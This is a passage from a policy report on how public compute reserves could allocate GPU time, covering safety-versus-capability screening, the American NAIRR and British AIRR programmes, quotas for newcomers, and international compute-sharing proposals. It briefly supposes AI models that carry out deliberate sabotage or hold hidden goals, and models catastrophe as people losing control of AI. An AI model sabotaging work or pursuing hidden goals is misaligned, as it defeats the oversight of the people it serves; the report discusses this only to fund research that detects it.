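The second team's good intentions don't settle whether it should get the chips. Almost any applicant can describe a project as safety research, and many will believe it. A trustee could ask which specific harm the result would reduce or measure, and how much it would help someone who only wanted a more powerful model. If reviewers thought the two benefits were equal, the error-finder would count as capability work under Anthropic's counting rule. That rule is sensible for a company that wants a conservative statistic,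 but a reserve that used it to choose projects would reject some of the most useful safety research, because tools for supervising advanced AI are often useful for building it too.

It may be better to change the project than to argue about whether it counts as safety research. The trustee could first award the team 20 chips for two weeks, or 6,720 GPU-hours, to train a small error-finder and test whether it catches deliberate sabotage that existing tools miss. If it does, the reviewers have a much better reason to approve the remaining 262,080 GPU-hours. If it only gets better at finding ordinary bugs, the project is mostly capability research and should look for commercial funding.

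The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, thinks regulators would struggle to separate safety from capability research, because companies know more than regulators do and most projects mix the two. To avoid relying on that judgement, its *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) proposes that AI companies spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and publish all the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that spent the safety share on capability research would then pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors.

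Requiring users to publish their results would deter misuse of a public reserve much less than misuse of compute that users pay for themselves. A start-up could use free compute to develop a better training method, publish it as the rules require, and still gain a reputation and perhaps an investor. Everyone else building powerful models would get the method too. A reserve therefore needs to check a project's purpose before it hands out compute. Publication can help auditors see afterwards whether the team did the project it described.

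### Award size, security and publication

Larger awards deserve more scrutiny. *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (Heim and Anderljung, 2022) recommended this for an American programme, then being planned, to give academics compute and data. Heim and Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford, argued that models tend to become more capable as developers train them with more compute, and that more capable models can do more good and more harm. Reviewers can also measure a project's compute in advance, but its stated purpose is a poor guide to its eventual use. For instance, a tool for discovering drugs can also help design toxic substances.

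A reserve might let one member of staff approve requests below 5,000 GPU-hours within a week, ask two outside experts to review requests from 5,000 to 100,000, and send larger requests to a full panel. These thresholds are illustrative. Under them, two experts would review the requests from the team that studies test behaviour and for the error-finder's trial, while the panel would review the request for the error-finder's main run.

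The number of chips a project uses is a weaker guide to its danger when the project starts with an existing model. Removing the safeguards from a powerful model takes far less compute than training it. A study of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon might use only a few chips, but its results could be more dangerous than those of a large project on how models behave during tests. The security check should therefore cover the people involved, the model they want to use, and anything harmful the project could release. The trustee might keep the trained error-finder on the reserve's own machines until reviewers had examined it.

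In return for the compute, users should normally publish their results and code by a fixed date, including the results of failed experiments. The AI Futures Project would let companies withhold some code by prior agreement, such as code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask outside auditors for further exceptions. It admits that if the publication duty were too strict, companies might avoid using their production systems in safety experiments for fear of leaking secrets, which would make the research less relevant to the models people use.

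The AI Futures Project tells auditors to ensure that any capability progress is published, since secrecy would let a company profit from it. For a reserve that wants to limit capability spillovers, it can make more sense to delay publication. The error-finder team could publish its evidence on sabotage at once but hold back the training method that would help build better programming models. It would also have to agree not to sell the method in the meantime, since secrecy would otherwise give it a commercial advantage.

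### Expert review or equal shares

Expert review takes time, and experts can overlook good ideas that don't resemble earlier work. Some people who could do useful safety research will never write a proposal. A research commons would instead give everyone in a defined research community an allowance of compute, without judging whose project is best. Its advocates compare it to a universal basic income, which the state pays without checking who deserves it.

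Giving away compute this way raises two worries. The first is that someone might use it to build something dangerous. A cap on each allowance reduces that risk, but does little about people who modify an existing model. The second is that if anybody can claim free GPUs, most of the compute may go to projects that have nothing to do with safety. Small allowances don't solve this, and might make it worse by letting more people in. Advocates therefore accept a light eligibility check that considers the type of user or project, but not the quality of the proposal.

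The 300 guaranteed chips could supply 2.63 million GPU-hours a year if they ran constantly. An equal split among 350 researchers, the number the Center for AI Safety reports having supported, would give each about 7,500 GPU-hours, enough to run an eight-GPU server for 39 days. The team that studies test behaviour would need more than four people's shares, and the error-finder would need 36. Researchers could pool their hours, but a newcomer whose idea needs a lot of compute would have to persuade dozens of colleagues, which would amount to a less formal kind of expert review.

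It would also be hard to keep the admission check light. Once membership is worth 7,500 GPU-hours, or about $20,000 a year, people have a reason to call themselves safety researchers. If 1,000 joined, each would get only 2,600 hours. The managers would then have to look more closely at what members do, which would bring back most of the judgement that the commons was meant to remove.

A reserve could combine the two approaches. If it kept 60 of the 300 chips for equal allowances, each of the 350 researchers would get about 1,500 chip-hours, enough to test an unusual idea on an eight-GPU server for eight days. The other 240 chips would support up to 65 projects a year like the study of test behaviour, or seven like the error-finder. Reviewers could look at the results of small experiments before awarding larger amounts, so they wouldn't have to judge every idea from a written proposal.

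### Why researchers also need access to models

Outside researchers need more than chips to study the most advanced models if the developers keep every copy. Heim and Anderljung predicted in 2022 that companies would increasingly refuse to let others download their models, partly to protect revenue and partly to prevent misuse. Researchers would instead have to use an application programming interface (API), which sends their questions to a model on the developer's computers. That prediction has largely held for the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

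Studying an existing model can cost very little. Heim and Anderljung estimate that a study of anti-Muslim bias in OpenAI's GPT-3 needed about $24 of API use, assuming 10,000 questions and 10,000 answers of about 20 tokens each, at 6 cents per thousand tokens. They cite an estimate of $9 million to $23 million for training PaLM, a large Google language model from 2022. Experiments with modern AI agents can use far more tokens than the GPT-3 study, but for some safety research, permission to test a leading model is more useful than a rack of GPUs.

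Heim and Anderljung therefore recommended that the American programme let researchers spend their compute budgets on models that other organisations host. They also wanted a common platform with structured access, which lets researchers study a model under agreed controls without getting a copy of it. Most models would be easy to access, but those with more potential for misuse would require a separate application, and the managers would monitor use for anything suspicious. The programme could expect researchers to put models they trained with public compute on the same platform.

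Developers would still have to cooperate. Heim and Anderljung hoped that some would cooperate because outside researchers find flaws and make the public more willing to trust a product, and they suggested paying others. A company might welcome researchers who find small flaws but refuse those who look for serious ones. Researchers who suspect that a model has hidden goals may also need to examine its internal calculations, and an ordinary API shows only what the model writes. The proposed platform would support that kind of study, but developers won't allow it unless they trust the platform's security.

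If a donor gave a trustee compute and permission to study the donor's models, the trustee could offer researchers both. The team that studies test behaviour could then run downloadable models on the reserve's chips and spend part of its award on queries to models it can't download.

### Requiring laboratories to set compute aside

A law that made AI companies use a fixed share of their compute for safety research could supply far more compute than a public reserve. At $2.74 an hour each, 300 H100s cost about $7.2 million a year. Five per cent of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending in the second quarter of 2026 was $278 million. At that rate, it would be about $1.1 billion a year, or about 150 times the cost of the H100s. Gan notes that Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

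The AI Futures Project suggests starting by reserving about 5% of a company's compute for safety research, a share small enough that spending it all on capability research instead would do little harm. Once the rules seemed to produce safety research rather than more powerful models, the government would raise the share to perhaps 25%. Companies would also have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers, which would leave about 5% for capability research. In its forecasts, the group assumes that the safety compute would advance capability as much as another 5% of the company's compute would, a spillover of about one fifth even with publication.

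Requiring a company to devote a minimum share of its compute to safety research does not guarantee any to outside researchers. The company's own safety staff can study unreleased models that outsiders cannot, and they know how those models work. But they depend on the company for their jobs and may hesitate to publish a result that would delay its next product. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, a company could meet its obligation by donating compute to independent safety nonprofits, though most companies would probably rather keep it for their own staff. A legislature that wanted independent research would have to specify how much compute companies must give to outsiders. A trustee could then distribute it under the same rules as the reserve's own chips.

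Enforcement would require better records than companies seem to keep now. Anthropic runs its compute as one pool and plans it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", according to the filing that Gan quotes. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log the GPU-hours of every job, with details such as the user, the chip and the model, and publish totals for capability research and other uses. In one of the paper's illustrations, capability research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. Dean and Larsen argue that with stronger auditing the error could stay around 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means six percentage points of total compute, it would be accurate enough to check a 25% safety share but not a 5% one.

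*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, suggests that the government first define when automated AI research becomes seriously risky, then give companies incentives to move resources to safer uses once it passes that point. IFP, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, includes research on society's resilience and on the models themselves among those uses. Fist and colleagues are not certain that slowing automated AI research this way would do more good than harm. Waiting would avoid an unnecessary quota, but it would leave independent researchers without guaranteed compute in the meantime.

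### Where a laboratory's extra safety compute could come from

A company that gives more compute to safety research has to take it from something else. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models one AI company during an 18-month period in which AI goes from fully automating programming to outperforming top human experts. The company starts with 50% of its compute going to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. Gan assumes these shares, though the safety share is close to Anthropic's estimate for its research compute.

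The model adds up the danger over the whole period into a total hazard, *H*, and turns it into a probability of catastrophe:

P = 1 − e^(−H).

Catastrophe here means that people permanently lose control of AI. The starting probability of 75% corresponds to a hazard of 1.39. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later hazard by the same proportion, so earlier discoveries protect people for longer.

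More compute makes this knowledge grow faster, but with diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of the learning at the starting safety share of 5% would happen without any dedicated compute, and that the other half grows with the square root of the share. Raising the share to 14.8% nearly triples the compute but makes learning only about 36% faster.

Taking compute for safety research from customers gives them less service but leaves AI capability advancing on the original schedule. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. Customers then wait longer for better models and for the compute that becomes free when capability research ends.

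The cheaper source depends on how much of that freed compute customers could use. If they could use nearly all of it and their share rose to 95%, any delay in finishing would cost them a lot, so Gan finds it cheaper to take the safety compute from them during the 18 months. If their share stayed at 45%, delay would cost them much less, and capability research should give up compute too. In the baseline case, taking compute only from customers becomes cheaper when their share after the period reaches 63.5%.

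Gan compares policies that cost customers the same amount of service, worth about 2.1 months of what they would normally receive during the period:

| Policy | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Modelled probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75.0% |
| Customers give up compute throughout | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Customers give up more compute early, then get it back | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
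| Capability research gives up compute, when customers can't use more than 45% | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |

The best policy that takes safety compute only from customers changes the shares in twelve steps. Safety gets more than a third of compute at first, and its share falls to 5% by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. Under this policy, the modelled probability of catastrophe falls to 51%. Taking compute from capability research as well would lower this by less than one percentage point, even if customers couldn't use the freed compute.

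These probabilities are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from an AI Futures Project example that used illustrative numbers. He then set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability to 40%. The model therefore assumes that safety research works well. If the starting probability is 25% instead, the best customer-funded policy lowers it to 14%. In one of the most pessimistic versions, safety research is less productive, its results apply less well to stronger models, and it also advances capability. A fixed safety share of 14.5% then leaves the probability at 98%.

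The best source of compute for the reserve also depends on the starting shares. If capability research already used more than 64% of compute, it would be the better source regardless of how much compute customers could use later. Anthropic's filing implies that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, and Gan concludes that the reserve's compute should come from capability research. But the 73% includes free Claude users and the company's internal use, so capability research's share could be below 64%.

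Gan models how one company divides its own compute and does not include outside researchers or competitors' reactions. The fall from 75% to 51% therefore can't show what a public reserve of 300 chips, or even 30,000, would achieve.

His results suggest that when a regulator has to fix the shares in advance, uncertainty about whether safety research will also advance capability matters much more than uncertainty about how productive it will be. In every version where safety research doesn't advance capability, the best fixed shares bring risk within 0.15 percentage points of what a fully informed regulator could have achieved with fixed shares. When it might, the gap can reach 5.9 points. Capability advances bring better models to customers sooner, so an informed regulator could have taken more compute from customers for safety with the same overall loss.

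## How universities, nonprofits and small firms get a guaranteed share

The trust deed in the earlier example reserved 400 of 1,000 chips for universities and nonprofits and 200 for small firms. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in the United States and the AI Research Resource (AIRR) in Britain are national programmes that already give such users free compute. Unlike California's CalCompute, both have machines running. Judging by their published rules, neither reserves a fixed share for any group, but their records are the best available evidence of how long applicants wait, how much compute they get and which applicants tend to succeed.

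### The American pilot

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's academic research, launched NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024. The pilot pools computers owned by supercomputing centres and technology companies. MeriTalk reports that by September 2026 it had supported more than 800 research projects, with help from more than 25 private partners. On 1 September the NSF announced an operations centre to run the portal and coordinate the suppliers. A bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill earlier in the year to establish NAIRR in law, but the programme still had no permanent status. Its users therefore depend on the NSF's budget and on the companies' willingness to keep contributing.

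Nonprofits could apply to the NAIRR Pilot from early on, but start-ups and small firms needed a federal grant first, according to *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through NAIRR Pilot* (Antypas, 2024). That condition probably excluded many of the young companies that struggle to rent GPUs. AI safety research was among the pilot's first priorities.

An applicant writes a proposal of less than three pages, and at least two reviewers assess it in a monthly round. A committee then matches successful projects to machines, and may grant less than a team requested. In its slides, the NAIRR Pilot (2025) promises a decision within three months, followed by one to three weeks to set the team up. The whole process can therefore take almost four months, which is no faster than the market was for Indian founders. It usually seems to be quicker, since people who apply by the 15th of one month typically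 hear by the end of the next, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

Every supplier has a representative on the matching committee. A team that wants only government-funded machines can ask the managers to hide its proposal from the private partners. UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* (2026) explains that the pilot also offers credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. A team that needs those credits apparently can't keep its proposal hidden, so a company could see a proposal that aims to find flaws in its own model.

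By about spring 2025, the NAIRR Pilot had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects. That is an acceptance rate of a little under 60%, though some requests may still have been under review. The rate is high for a free resource, but it leaves out people who never applied and counts a team as successful even if the committee gave it less than it requested.

The NAIRR pilot offered a modest amount of compute. CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot Estimating Compute*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the early pilot's machines had roughly as much computing power as 5,000 H100s. NAIRR projects could use only about 3.3 million hours on them, counted in GPU-hours or node-hours (a node is one server, often with several GPUs). Even if all of those were hours on eight-GPU nodes, the total would be 26.4 million GPU-hours, about a tenth of what the machines' 29,000 GPUs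 could provide in a year. Private donors have added more, including a pledge of a million H100-hours from the neocloud Voltage Park, equal to 114 chips running for a year, according to the company's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025).

According to *NAIRR Program*, a page from ALCF, a federal supercomputing centre, awards last twelve months and the call closes once the suppliers have committed all their resources. A good team that applies late could therefore get nothing.

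### The British programme

Britain's AIRR opened in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips in the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol and 1,024 Intel chips in Dawn, a machine in Cambridge. The numbers were the same in April 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a parliamentary answer by a science minister (Narayan, 2026). Running continuously, Isambard-AI can provide 47.7 million GPU-hours a year. The government plans to expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030. In October 2026, a newer Cambridge machine, Zenith, replaced Dawn in the main offer to first-time users.

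Applicants choose between several routes. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists three, and Sovereign AI, a £500 million government unit that backs British start-ups much as a venture fund would, runs another.

| Route | Open to | GPU-hours per project | Chips this would keep busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in universities, companies and other organisations | Up to 10,000 over 3 months | About 5 |
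| Rapid Access | Micro, small and medium organisations | Up to 20,000 over 3 months | About 9 |
| AI Open Access | Anyone working in the priority fields of science | 50,000 to 1.4 million over 6 or 12 months | About 6 to 320 |
| Sovereign AI | A few "strategically significant" start-ups | Up to 1 million | 114, if spread over a year |

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, estimates in *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* that Gateway users wait about a month from application to first use. Under the UK government's *AI open access call* (2026), applications closed on 17 July and the first projects could start on 24 August, just over five weeks later. That call offered 8 million GPU-hours, enough for 160 projects of the smallest size or five of the largest.

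Demand from start-ups was far greater. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU-hours in three months. This government publication is the source of the figure, which TechRadar gave without attribution. Supplying 67 million GPU-hours would take about 7,650 chips running nonstop for a year, or all of Isambard-AI for 17 months.

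Start-ups pay nothing for the hours, though, so they have good reason to ask for a lot. The average request was about 335,000 GPU-hours, and few of these firms would have bought that much at market prices. The total is therefore better evidence that founders want free compute than of how much they need.

In April 2026, the first six firms received a total of over 3 million GPU-hours, which Sovereign AI's *Our first investments* values at £14 million. That is about 4.5% of the hours start-ups had requested by June, and the six firms are about 3% of the applicants. The final share should be higher, because many applications may have arrived after these awards and officials were already talking to around 30 other firms. In June the unit doubled the compute available to start-ups, and it has since closed the round.

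### What compute buys researchers

To be worth the trouble, a guaranteed share of compute should lead to research that would not otherwise exist. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this question. Foundation models are large models, such as GPT-4 and Llama, that people adapt to many tasks. The team collected 34,828 papers accepted by eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024, and used keywords to pick out 5,889 about foundation models. The team then used a language model to find the number and type of GPUs reported in each paper, and surveyed 229 first authors, who answered for 312 papers.

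The typical paper used four GPUs, but the average was 46 because a few projects used far more. Institutions with more computing power tended to produce more highly cited papers, but the number of GPUs alone was only modestly linked to citations. At ICLR, the only one of the eight conferences that publishes its rejections, rejected papers used fewer GPUs on average than accepted ones, although the two groups overlapped heavily.

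None of this shows that compute caused the success. A famous laboratory has more GPUs, but it also has stronger students and more readers, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that resources, reputation and networks probably affect the results. Their conclusion that the advantage "translates into" a better chance of publication goes further than their data. Also, only about 17% of the papers gave a number of GPUs, and where the team could compare a paper with its author's answer, 46% of authors had used more than they had reported.

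The study may also understate how much a shortage of chips hurts. A team that couldn't get GPUs for its experiment wrote no paper, so it isn't represented in the 5,889 papers. Most researchers may have wanted more than four GPUs but been unable to get them.

Britain could produce better evidence from a process it already uses. UKRI chooses at random between some applicants whose proposals reviewers rated about equally, so the winners and losers should differ in little besides their compute. Comparing what the two groups had published two years later would be close to an experiment. UKRI would have to keep in touch with the losers and find out how many had got GPUs elsewhere.

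### How merit ranking favours the well equipped

Reviewers usually want to know whether a team can handle the chips it asks for. A team that has never run anything on 100 GPUs may waste most of its award, but checking for experience helps applicants who already have GPUs. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center advises in its *NAIRR FAQ* that earlier work on its machines helps substantiate a request. Reviewers for AI Open Access score "previous use of GPU compute". In 2025 the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity call for researchers* asked for previous use of compute for frontier AI research, along with some sign that the team lacked compute rather than expertise.

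A hypothetical reserve has a million GPU-hours to award. Four well-equipped laboratories ask for 250,000 each, and eight newcomers ask for 50,000 each. Reviewers give up to ten points for the idea and up to ten for evidence that the team can use the chips.

| | Four laboratories | Eight newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the idea | 7 | 8 |
| Score for evidence | 9 | 4 |
| Total score | 16 | 12 |
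| Hours awarded by rank alone | 1,000,000 | None |
| Hours awarded if newcomers have a quota of 400,000 | 600,000 | 400,000 |

The newcomers have the better ideas but get nothing, because the managers award hours in order of rank until none are left. Even if the idea counts double, the laboratories still win by 23 points to 20. The idea would have to count more than five times as much as the evidence for the newcomers to outscore them. The laboratories will also publish results from this year's award, which will raise their scores next year.

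With the quota, all eight newcomers get what they asked for, a total of 400,000 hours. Two laboratories get their full 250,000 hours, a third gets 100,000 and the fourth gets nothing. This is a loss, and if the reviewers were right to doubt the newcomers, some of the newcomers' hours will go to waste. The case for a quota is that reviewers can't learn whether newcomers are any good if the newcomers never get chips.

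### Rules that turn access into a guarantee

A quota for a broad group doesn't protect its weaker members from its stronger ones. If universities and nonprofits share 400 chips, a large university will outscore a five-person nonprofit just as the laboratories outscored the newcomers. The deed could give nonprofits their own part of the share, or set some of it aside for anyone who hasn't used the reserve before. UKRI does something similar in its Gateway route, giving first-time users priority among the best applications. But the number of new Gateway awards each fortnight depends on how busy the machines already are, so first-time users may still have to wait.

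A guaranteed share of the hours is also little use to a team that receives too few to finish its experiment. NAIRR's committee can cut a request to fit the available machines, which lets it help more teams but may leave some with incomplete results. To prevent this, each applicant would state a minimum award, the fewest hours that could answer its question, and the trustee would grant at least that many or none.

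A minimum request size, by contrast, keeps small projects out altogether. For one earlier call with a budget of 8 million GPU-hours, UKRI accepted only requests for between 200,000 and 1 million, so at most 40 teams could win. A nonprofit that needed 30,000 hours would have had to look elsewhere or overstate its needs.

Users also need to know their maximum wait. UKRI's one month is only a target, and NAIRR's three months covers only the decision on an application. A trustee could guarantee a maximum wait by promising to pay for commercial cloud time if its own chips weren't free by the deadline. The UK government's *Cloud access call*, a small scheme that could serve as a model, offered small and medium firms up to £400,000 of cloud credits per project. Firms had only one week in July 2026 to apply, which favours those with somebody on hand to write applications. In a severe shortage, though,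 credit holders would still have to queue.

In the AI Open Access call, officials kept the right to pause even awarded projects for "urgent national requirements", with as much notice as possible. They also set usage quotas over the life of each project, which should stop one team from saving up its hours and filling the machine in the final month.

Lotteries help where reviewers can't reliably tell good proposals apart. In the AI Open Access call, the applicants did the reviewing. The UK government's *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* (2026) required each of them to read up to five rival proposals and rate each from one to five stars. Officials divided applicants into pools so that nobody could improve their own ranking by marking others down, and disqualified anyone who missed the review deadline. Officials then sorted proposals into three tiers. The top tier got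 hours first, by partial lottery if there weren't enough, and some of the middle tier could win the remaining hours, also by partial lottery.

A lottery treats similar proposals more fairly than a ranking in which half a star can decide the result, but it doesn't guarantee any applicant a share. If half the qualified applicants win each time, one in eight will lose three times in a row. UKRI doesn't automatically carry unsuccessful Gateway applications over to the next round. A reserve could do so, and promise chip time in the third round to anyone who had qualified and lost twice. It would need to hold back enough hours to keep that promise.

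Some teams need engineering help as much as they need chips. A Gateway award expires after three months. To use its full award, a team that spends the first six weeks getting its software to run must then keep eight or nine chips busy, instead of five throughout. NAIRR's new operations centre will provide training and user support, according to ExecutiveGov, and Voltage Park offers researchers direct help along with its GPU-hours. Davies and Vipra recommend that public compute programmes offer other resources alongside hardware so that a wider range of organisations can benefit.

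Help that comes with small awards has to be cheap to be worthwhile. At $2.74 an hour, 10,000 GPU-hours are worth about $27,000, so a trustee could hardly justify assigning an engineer to each team for the whole three months. Ready-made software and a weekly help session would help more teams for the same money. NAIRR's start-up projects let people test their code before they write a full proposal, which also gives newcomers the evidence that reviewers ask for.

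### Whether small shares can support serious work

One objection to guaranteed shares is that they spread compute too thinly. A University College London group building language models for Welsh, Scottish Gaelic and other British languages has used more than half a million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. That is more than fifty Gateway awards of 10,000 GPU-hours each, and fifty teams working separately with one award each could not have built those models.

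Most research is much smaller. In the survey by Hao and colleagues, the median project took 123 days. Four GPUs running constantly for that long would use about 11,800 GPU-hours, and real projects would use less because their chips are idle some of the time. A Gateway award would therefore cover most or all of a typical paper's computing, but only if the team could finish within three months. Training a new model from scratch takes far more, and it was the only kind of work for which the study found significantly higher GPU use.

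A reasonably sized share can support both kinds of project. The 400 chips the deed sets aside for universities and nonprofits could supply 3.5 million GPU-hours a year. If the trustee gave 70 teams 10,000 hours each, it would still have 2.8 million hours, enough for about five projects the size of the British language models.

Large awards can begin with a trial, as in the error-finder example. UKRI released the full award in its Innovator route only after a team had shown that its plan was feasible and would work at a larger scale. UKRI accepted the use of at least 10,000 hours as one sign of this, although that proves only that the software runs, not that the idea is good.

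The objection is stronger for small firms. Their 200 chips could supply 1.75 million GPU-hours a year, enough for 87 Rapid Access-sized awards but not for two of Sovereign AI's largest. The trustee would have to decide whether to help many firms run experiments or a few firms build models, and announce its decision before anyone applied.

### Chosen firms and their rivals

Free compute also gives the firms that receive it an advantage over those that don't. The six British start-ups received an average of about £2.3 million worth of compute each. One of them, Cosine, sells AI agents that write software, and any British rival without an award has to pay for its own GPUs. Ministers were open about this aim. The UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* quotes the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, on "supporting strategic national champions".

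The government defends the awards on the grounds that firms competed for them in an open call. Officials judged applicants on strategic relevance, technical quality, potential to grow and need for compute. The public may also get something back, because the government has a right of first refusal on future investments in some of the six firms. But it would have to pay for any shares it bought, and owning part of a company would give it a reason to favour that company in the next round.

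British subsidy rules reduce the advantage by making firms spend their own money too. In the Gateway route, donated compute can cover at most 70% of a small firm's project costs for feasibility studies and industrial research, and 45% for experimental development, which is closer to a product. If officials used Sovereign AI's valuation of about £4.67 an hour, 10,000 hours would be worth £46,700, and a small firm doing experimental development would have to spend at least £57,000 of its own money to accept the full award.

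If a reserve charged small firms the market price, their advantage would be smaller, since they would gain only guaranteed access to chips. This would suit companies that have money but no credit rating, and the income would help replace the hardware. But guaranteed access is very valuable in a shortage, and the trustee would still be deciding which competitors got it. The trustee could admit every firm that met a published standard and, if there were too many, draw lots, giving recent winners the lowest priority.

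## How countries with little compute could get assured access

The American and British programmes mainly serve people in their own countries, and a laboratory in Accra or La Paz usually has no similar programme to apply to. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) observe that most such programmes are in high-income countries, so they may widen the gap in access between countries while narrowing it within them.

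### Who has the machines

In 2025, researchers at the University of Oxford counted only 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90% of the centres that other organisations use for AI work. *Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026) cites industry figures from 2024 that put Africa's share of the world's data-centre capacity of all kinds below 1%, though it has 17% of the world's population. The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access* (2023) found that in 47% of the 55 countries surveyed, neither Amazon, Google nor Microsoft offered local access to the kind of cloud computing that AI needs.

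These figures measure control of compute better than access to it. A programmer in Nairobi can rent GPUs in Ireland if she has a reliable connection and a way to pay, but she pays the same dollar price as a programmer in Boston. Dennis and colleagues calculated that moderate use of one leading AI model cost $18 a month in early 2025, or about 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Many people who only want to use a model may never need a reserve, because prices have been falling fast.

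People who want to adapt a model to a local language or crop disease need chips. Open models, which anyone may download, solve only part of their problem. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model can have an open licence and still be out of reach if the computers and skilled staff are in another country.

### Proposals for sharing compute between countries

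*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that a single international consortium be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI. A footnote adds that in some versions of the plan, the consortium could also supply computing power remotely through a "compute bank", whose managers would mainly monitor how much people used and what they used it for. The footnote doesn't cover who could apply, how much they would get or what they would pay.

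In return, member states would ban all other training runs above a fixed size. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10²⁴ total calculations, which is about 694,000 GPU-hours if an H100 sustains a plausible 400 trillion calculations a second. The British start-up that wanted 500 chips for eight weeks would have come within 4% of that limit. A country joining MAGIC would give up projects that a small company can attempt today, in exchange for an unspecified amount of remote computing. Members would also stop exporting AI chips to countries that stayed outside.

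Belfield (2024) proposes a different bargain in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An International AI Agency would set safety standards and check that countries followed them. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, only countries that passed could import large numbers of the most advanced chips. There would be no reserve of chips for these countries, because Belfield thinks such chips are hard to stockpile when new generations arrive so quickly. A poor country could therefore comply, get permission to buy chips, and still be unable to afford them. Belfield also wants the agency to help countries build computing infrastructure, but he doesn't design a fund for it.

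The Tony Blair Institute, a policy group founded by the former British prime minister, suggests a "GPU reserve fund" whose chips would serve as collateral, so that poorer countries could borrow to build data centres. Lenders would take the chips if a country defaulted, which is when it could least afford to replace them. Chips are also awkward collateral because they lose value before the loan is repaid. The reserve would be part of a larger Compute Development Fund, paid for by governments, companies and philanthropists. The larger fund would also subsidise access to AI servers, which would be much more useful to a researcher than the collateral.

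A fourth idea is to copy Gavi, an international alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries. Gavi pools their orders to get lower prices, raises money in five-year cycles, and asks each country to pay a larger share as its economy grows. *Building a Global Alliance for Compute Power*, a draft by the Brazilian research institute ITS Rio, proposes doing the same for compute, with regional hubs that would supply both chips and training.

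Pooling orders probably wouldn't make compute much cheaper, since even the combined demand of many poor countries is small compared with that of AI companies. If 50 countries each wanted 500 chips, their joint order would be 25,000, about the size of the smallest blocks AI labs now take. But pooling could help a great deal with contract terms. An alliance with reliable donors could sign the five-year contract that lenders want and divide the chips among countries that each need them for two months.

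ITS Rio also suggests "compute bonds". Gavi raises money early by selling bonds that governments have promised to repay over many years. This makes sense for vaccines, because a child vaccinated now stays protected. Donors who spent fifteen years repaying a bond for GPUs would still be paying long after the chips were obsolete. Bonds would better suit buildings and power connections, which last longer.

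In another Oxford study, Velasco and colleagues examined nine international funds, including Gavi and the Green Climate Fund. They recommend that no contributor hold more than 20% of the votes, that donors renew their commitments every three to five years, and that the fund keep enough cash for twelve months of planned spending. A fund renting 1,000 H100s at the mid-October price of $2.74 an hour would spend $24 million a year, so it would need another $24 million in reserve. If a large donor left, the reserve could let users finish their projects, but it wouldn't cover the remaining years of a long contract.

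Each country would write its own investment plan for compute, data and algorithms. Independent experts would review the plan, the first grant would usually last twelve months, and further money would depend on results. Velasco and colleagues call the framework preliminary and say that nobody has tested it on AI. They also acknowledge that spending on compute may take money from health and schools, and that a country that waits may be able to buy the same ability for less.

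| Proposal | Who would hold the compute | Who would benefit | Main condition | What it would assure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC's compute bank | The consortium | Not specified | Members ban large training runs elsewhere | Monitored remote access, amount unspecified |
| Belfield's chip agreement | Each buyer | Countries that meet the agency's standards | AI regulation, chip tracking and audits | Permission to import |
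| Tony Blair Institute's reserve fund | A joint public, private and charitable fund | Countries building data centres | Not specified | Security for loans |
| ITS Rio's alliance | The alliance and its regional hubs | Developers in underserved regions | Countries pay a rising share | Joint purchasing and shared access |
| Velasco and colleagues' framework | Left to each country's plan | Low- and lower-middle-income countries | An approved plan, then results | Money in stages |

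According to ITS Rio, the United Nations' advisory body on AI proposed a fund in 2024 that would include a shared pool of computing for developers from low-income countries. Velasco and colleagues report that the Secretary-General followed in 2025 with a plan for a global AI fund and a service to match in-kind donations with countries that need them. The service could accept donated GPU-hours, but the supply would depend on what donors chose to offer.

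### India's national pool

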